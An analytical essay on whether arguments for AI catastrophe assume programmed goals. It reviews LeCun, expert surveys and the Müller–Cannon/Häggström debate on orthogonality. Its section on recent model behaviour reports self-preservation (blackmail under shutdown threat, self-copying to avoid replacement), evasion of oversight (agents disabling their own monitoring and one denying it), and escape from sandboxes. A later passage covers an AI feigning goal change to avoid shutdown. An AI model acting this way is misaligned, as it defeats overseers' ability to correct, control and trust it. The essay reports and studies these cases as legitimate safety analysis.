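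Both sides mostly assumed that people would write the machine's objective. LeCun's case depended on this even more than Russell's did. He thought AI would be much easier to control than humans because its handlers could modify its objective directly, though he added that part of the objective should be trainable. Developers can't edit a finished language model's objective this way, because it has no written one, but they can retrain the model and see whether its behavior improves. So if skeptics are right that modern systems have no programmed goals, their objection weakens LeCun's case as well as Russell's coffee robot argument.

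LeCun could answer that language models are the wrong design. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to be "objective-driven", with built-in guardrails. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that objectives, or drives, are also behind the behavior of humans and animals. So one of the best-known critics of the coffee-robot story wants to build machines with objectives that people design, though he would give each machine several objectives and add safeguards.

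*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment* notes that LeCun named hunger, pain and curiosity as likely built-in motives for an autonomous machine, and argues that each would give it reasons to stay alive and gain power. If that is right, his design would produce drives for survival and power, which he saw no reason to build in.

### What models have done since

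Researchers have since tested language models for self-protective behavior. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* describes an Anthropic study in which chatbots, including the company's own, sometimes resorted to blackmail when a user threatened to turn them off. In a study by Apollo Research, OpenAI models copied themselves to another drive to try to avoid being replaced by a more obedient model.

These results contradict the claim that self-protective behavior appears only if someone programs it in, because no programmer wrote instructions for blackmail or escape. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because researchers designed the situations to create a conflict and the models misbehaved only some of the time.

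Some incidents in 2026 happened outside such experiments. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an ABC News report from October, describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

LeCun is not alarmed by the year's incidents with rogue agents. He discussed them in an interview with Fortune, which Forlini (2026) published on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a system under test away from the outside world.

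Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they did anything that would take them out. A pocket calculator would not leave a leaky sandbox. The explanation also fits the monitoring cases poorly, because those agents weakened the checks on their own behavior, though OpenAI disclosed those cases after LeCun spoke. His point is stronger if he means that the incidents show no wish to survive. The model that broke into Hugging Face was carrying out an assigned attack, and nothing in that account suggests it was trying to save itself.

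Others think the models are copying what they have read. Futurism says that apparent self-preservation probably comes from patterns models pick up in training, and warns against equating it with the survival drives of animals. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes the more general view that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. The problem resembles Russell's example of a robot that learns to want coffee by watching people. LeCun may be right that the models have no drive like ours, but a model that blackmails someone because the situation resembles a story still does harm.

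Bengio's explanation is closer to Omohundro's. In the January report, Fortune says that systems trained to optimize for outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead. Nobody would have written these objectives, so the skeptics' point about programming wouldn't apply to them.

The explanations predict different behavior. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done, as LeCun said of the coffee robot. If a model is imitating stories, its behavior should depend more on how closely its situation resembles one. OpenAI's suggestion of over-persistence fits the first explanation better, and the blackmail fits either. Most of the evidence so far shows that models sometimes behave this way, which refutes the title of Yampolskiy's entry but not LeCun's claim that good engineers could prevent it.

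### The second survey and its headings

In 2023, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy dropped the six classes and sorted objections under ten headings "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". These include "Crux of Time Illusion", for the view that the danger is too far off, and "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias", for the view that only certain experts may speak.

Claims about goals and programming appear under six of the headings. The largest share is under "Negative Anthropocentricism", the authors' own term for the belief that some qualities belong only to humans and that machines could never have them. Others are under "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith", which includes a quotation from Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Vinding argues that a runaway AI would be harder to program than one that achieves its goals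 properly, and that worried people underestimate how hard programmers already try to make software do what they intend.

The table gives the main passages. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that assigns a score to every outcome and always chooses the action with the highest average score.

| Heading | What skeptics say | The authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry | Utility functions are too narrow to lead to general AI, and future systems will be very different | This may be true, but safety research needs all the time it can get |
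| "Something" Is Impossible Illusion | The machine in the disaster stories would be too unstable to become intelligent | A well-executed goal in the wrong direction is extremely stable |
| We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI | An AI wouldn't improve itself unless someone gave it the desire to | Improving itself would help it reach the goal it has |
| Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith | A runaway AI is harder to program than a well-behaved one | The machine's persistence doesn't come from programming but from pursuing its goal efficiently |
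| Negative Anthropocentricism | AI systems won't be expected-utility maximizers | Humans aren't complete optimizers, but AI systems can be |
| Miscellaneous | A superintelligence needn't have goals, and most risk arguments start by assuming that it does | People build AI systems to have goals now and will probably go on doing so |

The reply to Vinding restates instrumental convergence, and that part is sound. Vinding also suggests that a very capable system's subgoals might replace its original goal, so that a machine built to play chess might no longer aim to play chess. The reply treats this as another reason for alarm, because a system whose goals change is less predictable. That may be right, but it does not defend the argument Vinding was attacking, which assumes that the machine keeps its goal.

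"Negative Anthropocentricism" is a strange heading for the point about expected-utility maximizers, which comes from an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah said that AI systems will be optimizers in the way humans are, relying on many rules of thumb, so he wasn't claiming that any ability is unique to humans. But the paper puts false projections "in either direction" under this heading, so it covers skeptics who say machines will be like people as well as those who say they can't be. Shah was disputing only the prediction that AI systems will maximize expected utility, since the paper also reports his view that systems that don't maximize anything could still be dangerous.

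The last row of the table is the most direct statement of the programmed-goal objection in either survey. In some ways it is an improvement, because it drops the word "programmed" and attacks the assumption that a superintelligence would have goals at all. It appears under "Miscellaneous", subtitled "Other Perspectives, Poorly-Formed Arguments, Clueless". The reply there is reasonable, since companies do want systems that pursue objectives. But Bostrom's argument needs goals that stay fairly stable from one situation to the next, and building systems that complete tasks doesn't guarantee that.

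### Mistaken by definition

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort objections by the mistake behind each one, so they have no heading for a substantive critique. They concede in passing that the point about utility functions "may be true", and they find some merit in the view that human values are too imperfect to impose on machines, but they still classify both objections as mistakes. A reader who looks only at the headings will conclude that all skeptics are confused, because the headings don't show which of them Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy partly agree with.

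One argument in the survey's miscellaneous section is a reason to distrust surveys like this one. People who find the first arguments for AI risk weak tend to walk away, while those who find them convincing stay and hear the deeper ones. As a result, most people who know the reply to any given objection were already believers, and nearly all of them will think the objection fails. This would happen even if the believers were wrong. The survey mentions the argument mainly to explain why poor skeptical arguments still circulate in public, but it applies at least as well to the survey itself, whose two authors believe in AI risk and find a mistake in every objection they collect.

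They are more careful about motives, at least in one place. Under "Something Else Takes Priority", they write that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive or hidden agenda, and suggest that readers consider the question for both sides of the debate. Declining to comment is right for people who have no evidence about motives, and Baum might have applied this policy more strictly to Pinker.

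It doesn't fit well with the rest of the survey. The introduction expresses the hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". The survey later quotes, with no sign of disagreement, a response to Peter Bentley that says he "is simply offended". It also invites readers to ask why anyone would push "an otherwise weak argument" so hard, which assumes the argument is weak before raising the question of motive.

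### The test statement in both surveys

The test statement is "The danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal, and nobody would build that." The first half is about what AI-risk writers assume, and it isn't among the 36 objections Yampolskiy lists in his first survey. He would probably call the speaker a skeptic of a straw man. The second half belongs in the survey's technical class, beside LeCun's remark about talented but careless engineers, so Yampolskiy's classes don't settle whether the claim is right.

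Yampolskiy's best answer to the second half of the objection, that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a machine, is in his introduction, not among his replies to objections. He says there that someone could design a dangerous AI on purpose, and he calls this the strongest argument against skepticism. Calling such a machine foolish would not deter a terrorist. In the 2019 debate, Bengio similarly worried that one person might unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. But LeCun was talking about accidents, and deliberate misuse doesn't show that accidents are likely. One of the 25 objections that Yampolskiy leaves for later is that malevolent use is a human problem, not a computer problem.

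In the second survey, the first half of the statement fits best under "Miscellaneous", next to the complaint that risk arguments assume goals. The second half closely resembles "don't build such stupid systems!", a reply to the idea of machines with a goal of self-preservation, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put under "Negative Anthropocentricism". The label is wrong, because the remark is advice to engineers and makes no claim about what only humans can be. In a footnote that is more useful than the heading, they note that the remark is technically an argument for AI safety, though its author didn't intend it as one. To follow the advice, engineers need some way to tell which systems to avoid before they build them.

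## Severin Field's survey of what AI experts believe

Yampolskiy lists people who haven't read the literature among his types of skeptic, but he doesn't measure how common they are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe.) He concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with that research than from disagreement with it. If this were true of the programmed-goal objection, the objection would be a misreading.

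### The sample and the questions

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the people on his list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge safety fellowship where he did the project. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship.

About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were safety researchers and 8% did something else. Field's exact shares correspond to whole numbers of people if the total is 86 (57 academics, 14 industry staff, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), but not if it is 111. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, which may explain the smaller total. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements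 about AI.

Respondents first rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field transcribed 42 of the researcher Vael Gates's interviews with AI experts, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI risk, and turned the top nine into statements. He sorted them into priority, technical and other concerns, following Yampolskiy's classes.

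The table shows the answers most relevant to the programmed-goal objection, all given before the reading. The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
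| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About half the respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, so LeCun's view that someone would have to build them in was not the majority view. Safety researchers averaged only about a third of a point higher than academics on this question, but the two groups were more than a point and a half apart on the off switch. In this small sample, the main disagreement was about whether people could control AI, not about whether it would develop drives.

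The wording makes some of these answers hard to interpret. Field wrote that the drives would "spontaneously emerge", but in Bostrom's argument an agent protects itself because doing so serves a goal it already has. A careful reader of Bostrom might object to the word "spontaneously", and someone who thinks that models copy human behavior from their training data might agree with the statement for a reason other than Bostrom's.

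"Tools without their own goals" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI systems will have no goals at all, or that they will have only the goals people give them. The paperclip machine has only the goal someone gave it, so a person could agree with the statement in the second sense and still think AI might kill everyone.

### Two worldviews

Field found that experts who thought future AIs would be tools tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could turn AIs off. They also wanted AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, to arrive sooner. Experts who expected drives to emerge in AIs were more likely to say that researchers should worry about catastrophe. He calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

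Field's evidence is correlations between pairs of answers, and he includes any statistically significant correlation of 0.25 or more. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlations also don't show that experts fall into two camps, because experts spread evenly from very relaxed to very worried could produce the same pattern.

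The names of the worldviews combine two questions, whether AI will have goals and whether people can control it. LeCun wants to build machines with objectives and is confident people will control them, so he fits neither worldview. Someone could also think AI will always be a tool and still be very worried about what a government might do with it.

### How many had heard of instrumental convergence

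Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew the concept "well" or "fairly well". Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, but it can't be worked out from his table because he combines the people who had only heard of the concept with those who had never heard of it.

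The corrected figures still show a gap in knowledge. Among academics, 70% knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence, compared with 26% for empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

But people can have an idea without knowing its technical name. 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and 63% knew at most the name of the theory that predicts them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% were in both groups and had reached something like the theory's conclusion without having studied it.

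### Does unfamiliarity explain the skepticism?

In his conclusion, Field says unfamiliarity with safety concepts "strongly correlated" with lower estimates of the risk. The correlation he reports between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation.

Of the respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 20 people knew the concept that well, so the difference amounts to two or three people. The gap is larger for scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers probably account for part of both gaps, since they tend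 to know the terms and to worry about AI risk.

Worry about AI could also lead people to learn more about it. People who fear AI have a reason to keep reading, while people who find the first arguments weak tend to stop, as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy acknowledged in their survey.

The reading experiment could have helped to show which way the influence runs. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four passages:

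- an excerpt from a short piece by Russell on why AI might be dangerous;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

If skeptics doubt the danger because they haven't heard the arguments for it, hearing those arguments should make them more concerned. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that skeptics mainly lack information.

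The experiment is weak evidence for either view. If the software divided the 87 remaining respondents evenly, only about 22 people read each passage. The reading also took less than five minutes. Russell's piece was a poor test of the programmed-goal objection. If the excerpt included his remark about a utility function specified by the designer, skeptics would have taken it as confirming the objection.

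As further support, Field points out that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought the risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have held both views. This common form of skepticism doesn't dismiss the subject.

Even a strong link between skepticism and unfamiliarity would not show that the objection is wrong. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may know from daily work that nobody writes a final goal into a language model. Reading about AI risk does not always prevent the misreading either, since popular accounts such as Torres's describe machines with assigned goals.

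Nine in ten of the people invited to take part did not answer, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the survey probably understates how unfamiliar AI experts are with safety research, and may understate how skeptical they are.

### Later surveys

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers expected AI systems to change gradually from "assistants" or "tools" into autonomous developers of AI. But an autonomous system can still be working on an assigned task, so we can't infer from this forecast whether they expected AI to have goals of its own.

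Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about goals more directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Experts who rated it gave, on average, about a 17% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments added no new safeguards, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective steps. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of human extinction. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts.

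Some of the experts' comments resemble the programmed-goal objection. One doubted that any AI tool was advanced enough to create its own goals yet. Another said that harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals." This expert seems to deny that AI has goals while accepting that training can make it dangerous, so the comment wouldn't reassure anyone worried about learned behavior.

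The definition that Saeri and colleagues gave the experts covered more than programmed goals. It included reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behavior elsewhere. An expert who thinks nobody programs goals into AI could therefore have given a high estimate, believing that training produces bad goals, or a low one, believing that it produces none. The average combines both kinds of answer.

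### The missing question

None of Field's nine statements distinguishes between programmed and learned goals. His optional question about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI came closer. One respondent wrote that "LLMs [large language models] are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives." Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn about AI are talking only about LLMs. The first comment is a modern version of the objection and the second is one of the usual replies, but nobody knows how many other respondents would agree with either.

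A better survey could ask people on both sides:

- Will the most capable AI systems get their goals mainly from code, from training or from users' instructions, or will they have no stable goals?
- Does the best argument for catastrophic risk need programmers to write in the system's goal?
- If nobody writes in the goal, does that make a catastrophe less likely, more likely or neither?

A skeptic who thinks Bostrom's argument requires a programmed goal has misread it, whatever turns out to be true of AI. A skeptic who knows that a learned goal would be enough, but expects training not to produce stable goals, is making a substantive critique. Surveys that ask questions to separate the two should also ask them of worried experts, because some of them may have accepted the argument without understanding it. The answers wouldn't show whether someone uses the objection as a rhetorical move, because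 that depends on the speaker's aims.

### Where the test statement would go

Field didn't ask respondents what AI-risk writers assume, so his survey doesn't cover the first half of the test statement, that the danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal. The second half, that nobody would build such a machine, belongs with his technical statements, next to the one about tools without goals. But he didn't ask what engineers would choose to build, so his percentages don't show how many experts would agree with the second half.

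Field would probably assign someone who made the statement to the "controllable tool" worldview and suspect that they hadn't read the literature. He may well be right about many of them. But agreeing that nobody writes final goals into modern systems doesn't put a person in either worldview, because MIRI also agrees and would side with Field's most worried respondents on nearly everything else.

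## Müller and Cannon's argument about intelligence and goals, and Häggström's reply

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers who were colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology, argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for AI risk fails on the question of whether an AI would keep a goal once it had one. Field's survey didn't ask about this.

Müller and Cannon's argument concerns claim 5 of the programmed-goal objection, that an intelligent system would revise a bad goal. Because it is about whether an AI would keep its goal rather than who wrote the goal, it applies equally to goals learned in training. Among the arguments closely related to the objection, scholars have most clearly treated this one as a substantive critique. Olle Häggström thinks it fails and wrote a paper in reply.

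Müller and Cannon reduce the case for AI risk to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. They object as follows:

1. The premise about losing control relies on *general* intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains, so it is like a human mind but better.
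2. The orthogonality thesis relies on *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.
3. An argument can't use a word in two senses, so the premises don't combine as they stand.
4. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a superintelligence should be able to do this too. It is then hard to believe that it could have just any goal.
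5. Suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A system that only looks for means within a fixed task, as a Go program does, stays inside the task and threatens nobody.
6. To become dangerous, the system would have to think beyond its task. But if its thinking can widen that far, there is no good reason for it to stop short of the system's own goals, and the problem in step 4 returns.

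Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each keeps its own meaning. They object only to combining them.

### How far a Go program can think

Müller and Cannon illustrate step 6, the crux of the argument, with a soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to decide which battles matter and may lose one on purpose to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a dangerous AI would have to reason like the general. For example, Omohundro's imaginary chess computer threatens people only because it stops reasoning about chess moves and starts reasoning about its electricity supply.

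Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts that AI-risk writers seem to allow it. It can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and it can conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They say this restriction "seems to be arbitrary".

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the case for AI risk. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They reply that people who warn about AI would have to state and defend this view, and haven't. The second is to claim that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. They allow that this is possible but think it needs a good deal of defense. This second claim became the main point in dispute.

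Müller and Cannon conclude that a highly capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they might have made a mistake. They also asked for criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, in a thread called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* ("xrisk" means existential risk), and wrote there that they were not denying the risk. One commenter pointed out that most worried people believe only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it would. Müller and Cannon called the point important and accepted that the argument might not need the stronger premise.

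### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He starts from a passage in which Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals:

- **It can't reflect on them.** Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can.
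- **It can reflect on them but doesn't.** He thinks it would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, and says this may depend on the design.
- **It reflects on them but doesn't revise them.** This is his own answer for nearly all cases.
- **It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because by an AI's goal he simply means what it acts to achieve.

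Häggström bases the third answer on Bostrom's argument that an agent judges any proposed goal by the goal it already has, but he allows for exceptions. In his example, a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

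Häggström then turns to the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have. He says a thought being "accessible" could mean that the program can consider whether it is true, or that the program can also come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can. Whether it comes to believe a thought depends partly on whether the thought is true, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

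One of the thoughts is that killing all humans has "negative utility". Häggström says that if the phrase means "fewer wins at Go", the thought is false and a clever program will reject it. If it means "less pleasure and more suffering in the world", the program can accept the thought without changing its behavior, because its only goal is to win at Go.

Häggström's reply succeeds against the charge that the argument for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals can go with intelligence, and it leaves an agent free to reflect on its goals. A system could therefore outperform people in every domain, including moral philosophy, and still have the goal of making paperclips. Müller and Cannon say that the thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", so their critique, though more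 careful than most, rests partly on a misreading.

The reply also shows what is wrong with step 6, since a system can consider more means without reconsidering its ends. The OpenAI model that took material from Hugging Face did this when it left its test environment only to finish its task.

Häggström is less convincing about people, who are the best evidence for step 4. He suggests that people change goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas a paperclip maximizer knows exactly what it wants. He compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. But many people with addictions wish they didn't want the drug, and some quit.

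The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This reply is consistent, but it makes final goals stable by definition, since he could redescribe any change of goal in the same way. It leaves open whether a real system would have a final goal in this strict sense.

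Häggström acknowledges much of this problem. He says there is "a bit of circularity" in his answer, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. That assumption matters a great deal for trained systems. If training produces a loose collection of habits and preferences, the system may be more like a person than like the paperclip maximizer, and its goals might well change.

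An AI's reflection on its goals would help Müller and Cannon's argument only if the AI changed its mind for the better. In the thread, they said they had perhaps assumed that the results of such reflection wouldn't be random. A commenter replied that the results could be far from random and still be terrible, for example if reflective AIs all came to see humans as evil beings who had enslaved them.

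### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström thinks his reply would fail if three contested views in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, a paperclip maximizer could reason its way to morality and give up paperclips.

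Müller and Cannon admit that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction is ethically best. They don't hold this view themselves, and they say that such an extinction might not harm anyone. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a machine for which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. It might turn all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are certainly not that arrangement.

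The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks that even the Tall Order wouldn't make a superintelligence good. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he still takes the Tall Order's views seriously because many philosophers hold them. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths, and about 41% toward moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. At most about 41% can therefore hold both views, and the true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, people who believe in moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

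Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not about what such judgments cause. A professor of ethics could write excellent papers on cruelty and feel no reluctance to be cruel. A strong internalist would accept that she could exist but deny that she sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong when she says it is. Similarly, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't meant it, which Dung calls "not comforting."

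This is a good argument, and it reveals a problem in the Tall Order much like the one Müller and Cannon claimed to find in the case for AI risk. "Knowing" what is right can mean being able to give the right answers, or it can mean also being moved by them. Great intelligence plausibly guarantees the right answers. But internalism makes motivation part of "knowing" only in the fuller sense, and nobody has shown that intelligence guarantees that kind of knowledge.

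Dung also answers the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that moral learning and general learning depend on each other and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, a system that becomes very intelligent will by default become sensitive to moral considerations too, and engineers couldn't easily remove that sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that a system could have every moral ability and still have no motivation to use it.

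That reply is less complete, because Railton is talking about what usually happens when a mind learns, and Dung mainly shows what could happen. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, points out that the orthogonality thesis can mean either that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any goal. Bostrom, Häggström and Dung defend something close to the first reading. Readers who take away the second will overestimate how much they can infer from the thesis about the machines that companies will build.

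For evidence about real systems, Dung appeals to reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to do extremely well under almost any scoring rule. One game-playing system learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. Dung suggests that the scoring rule determines the system's final goal, so skill and goals can vary independently in current AI, including commercial language models, much as Bostrom said.

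A skeptic who accepts that nobody writes final goals into a language model will reasonably object here that the goals a system learns may differ from the rule used to score it. Dung himself says it is unclear how far his reasoning extends beyond reinforcement learning, or whether developers could train a superintelligence's wide range of abilities with just any scoring rule. But if learned goals do drift from the scoring rule, that gives no reason to expect good ones, since a system could also end up with a bad goal that nobody had rewarded.

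### Häggström's doubts about his own side

Häggström had already looked for weaknesses in the theory he defended in 2021. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he probes the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses from four directions:

- **Self-referential goals.** Some goals are about the mind that has them. Bostrom's own example is a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Goals like this are rare and odd, so they limit the orthogonality thesis without doing it much harm.
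- **Tegmark's physics challenge.** The physicist Max Tegmark argues that physics describes the world as an arrangement of particles, and that it is very hard to define a goal rigorously in those terms. A machine told to help human souls reach heaven might learn that there are no souls, and its instructions wouldn't say what to do next. This worry is more serious, because nearly every goal people care about uses everyday concepts that a better theory of the world might replace.
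- **Moral realism.** This is the possibility that moral truths exist and would move any mind clever enough to find them.
- **Human motivation.** People don't divide neatly into final goals and the means to them. If the only general intelligence we know doesn't fit the theory, an artificial one might not fit it either.

Häggström writes in the introduction that he means to show that the range of the theses needs more work, not that they are wrong or useless. He calls the criticisms "far from conclusive". The last criticism bears most directly on current AI, because a model that learns from human writing may inherit some of the human muddle.

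Häggström explored another exception with the economist James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), they argue that an AI might change its own final goal to deal better with others. They say this usually requires that the AI expects the change to serve its present goal, that it cares how others treat it, and that others can see at least part of what it wants.

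In their simplest case, an AI promises Alice a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice it will have no reason to give her the reward. Suppose her niceness is worth 10 to the AI and it loses 3 by giving the reward. If Alice expects the AI to cheat, she will be mean and it will get nothing. If it visibly changes itself so that it would lose 5 by breaking its promise, keeping the promise becomes the better choice, so Alice can trust it and it ends up with 10 − 3 = 7.

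A series of such changes can take an AI far from its original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks make this worthwhile by their new standards. The original paperclip maximizer now opposes paperclips, although each change seemed sensible to it at the time.

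So claim 5 is correct that an intelligent system might revise its goal. But the AI in these examples does so to gain trust or avoid a fight, and how it changes the goal depends on who has power over it. Miller and colleagues say that an AI far stronger than everyone else would have no such reason to change, and that the orthogonality thesis would apply to it in full. They reject only the strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment, and not the weak version, on which there is some environment where each combination is possible.

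Häggström (2020) reproduces the abstract of the published version on his blog, in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*. It ends, "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI." That claim is a little too strong. In the story that opens the preprint, a young AI worries that its programmers will switch it off, so it comes to value humanity's flourishing, and later has no wish to turn people into paperclips even though it could. Miller and colleagues add, though, that the AI would have served its original goal better by only pretending to change. The good outcome therefore depends on people being able to check the AI's goals. They can't yet read a trained network's goals with any confidence, so at present the AI would have little reason to change its goal rather than pretend to.

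Häggström reaches different verdicts on different versions of the objection. He rejected as a misunderstanding Steven Pinker's claim that a machine would protect itself only if someone programmed it to. He had already answered a similar point in June 2014, when the Swedish blogger Per Kraulis wrote that drives to survive and take over come from evolution and would hardly exist in an AI. But he considers it an open question whether a machine would keep its goal, and has published reasons for doubt on both sides.

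### Thorstad on how much power an AI would want

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the danger for reasons that don't depend on a programmed goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, the second is that many agents would therefore seek power, and the third is that many would seek it so strongly that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and he thinks writers mostly defend the weaker ones.

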